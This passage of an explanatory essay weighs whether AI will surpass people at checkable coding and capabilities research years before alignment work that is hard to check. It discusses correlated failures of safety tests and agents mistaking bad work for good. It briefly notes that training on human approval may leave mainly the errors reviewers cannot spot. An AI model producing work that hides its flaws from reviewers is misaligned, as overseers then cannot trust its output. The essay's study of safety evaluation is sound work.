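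The calculation shows that making today's kind of model larger won't be enough, but it doesn't show whether a new learning method would be. Forethought expects automated researchers to find one, since the human brain shows that efficient learning is possible. It adds that a learning method often carries over to new fields even when a trained model doesn't. For example, the method behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on one couldn't play the other. Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could tell which new method was best without a varied supply of real problems.

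Patel doesn't think inefficiency will prevent AI from automating common office work. A company can spread one enormous training bill over billions of uses. Inefficiency is a more serious problem in a field with little material to learn from. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Patel's argument is therefore a reason to allow more time for AI to reach expert level in conceptual alignment research.

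### What if AI masters checkable work first?

The most important case for safety is one where AI surpasses people at coding and other checkable work years before it surpasses them at alignment work that is hard to check. Companies could then build stronger systems much faster without getting correspondingly better at telling whether those systems are safe.

Suppose AI passes the best people at checkable research after one year. The worked forecast roughly estimates a 30% chance that it would need more than another two years to pass them at judging safety if stalls never happened. Allowing for a stall raises that chance to about 58%. The calculation treats the two skills as unrelated, but automated researchers might find ways to shorten a stall.

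Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect safety research to be harder to automate reliably than research on making models more capable. They argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a system would do something harmful when it could cause serious damage, but they can't safely test it in that situation. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results imply about how the system would behave.

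Experts in other fields have also made such judgements badly, and later experiments corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiment and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment may not get a second chance, because an error could come to light only through the release of a dangerous system. They also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

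Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of five safety tests wrongly clears a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will clear it in about one case in 3,000 (0.2⁵). Now suppose a shared assumption makes all five fail together in 10% of cases. Each test is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but all five now clear the system in about one case in ten. An assessor who missed the shared assumption would underestimate the risk about 300-fold, even with the right error rate for every test.

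Reports from people who use these systems also suggest a gap. A Redwood Research author tried to automate small safety projects and found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. Agents made weak choices or mistook bad work for good. According to the post, agents' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that the gap may be smaller, because most research is hard to evaluate and depends on choosing good questions. A company training a model to do drug research can't wait to see whether a drug cures patients before each update to the model. Even in capabilities research, a better benchmark score may not mean a more useful model. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to teach models research judgement, and their methods might also work for safety research. The essay accepts that the final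 question, whether a superintelligent system is safe, is exceptionally hard to check, and that capabilities research may still speed up more than safety research.

Some of the apparent gap may also close sooner than its size suggests. A 20-fold difference in time horizon is about 4.3 doublings. If the shorter horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, it will reach the longer one's current level in about 16 months. At half that rate, it would take about 31 months. The lag for alignment could be longer, because the shorter horizon in this comparison comes from METR's tasks, most of which are far easier to score than a judgement about safety.

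*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives another reason to be cautious about judging a task uncheckable. The earliest models' attempts were so poor that a checklist could hardly have separated better from worse. The same checklist became useful once models produced partly correct work. Some conceptual tasks may also become checkable as models improve, but only if experts can eventually agree on what belongs on the checklist.

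The arguments for a gap are stronger, because commercial pressure can improve AI's general research judgement without supplying the missing evidence about whether a safety judgement was right. How long the gap lasts is much less certain and depends partly on how developers use the skills that arrive first. Carlsmith proposes using AI that is good at experiments to improve how people evaluate conceptual work, for example by studying how a model's behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check. That would take time and computing power that a company could otherwise use to build its next model, and Carlsmith lists not providing enough of either among the serious ways the plan could fail.
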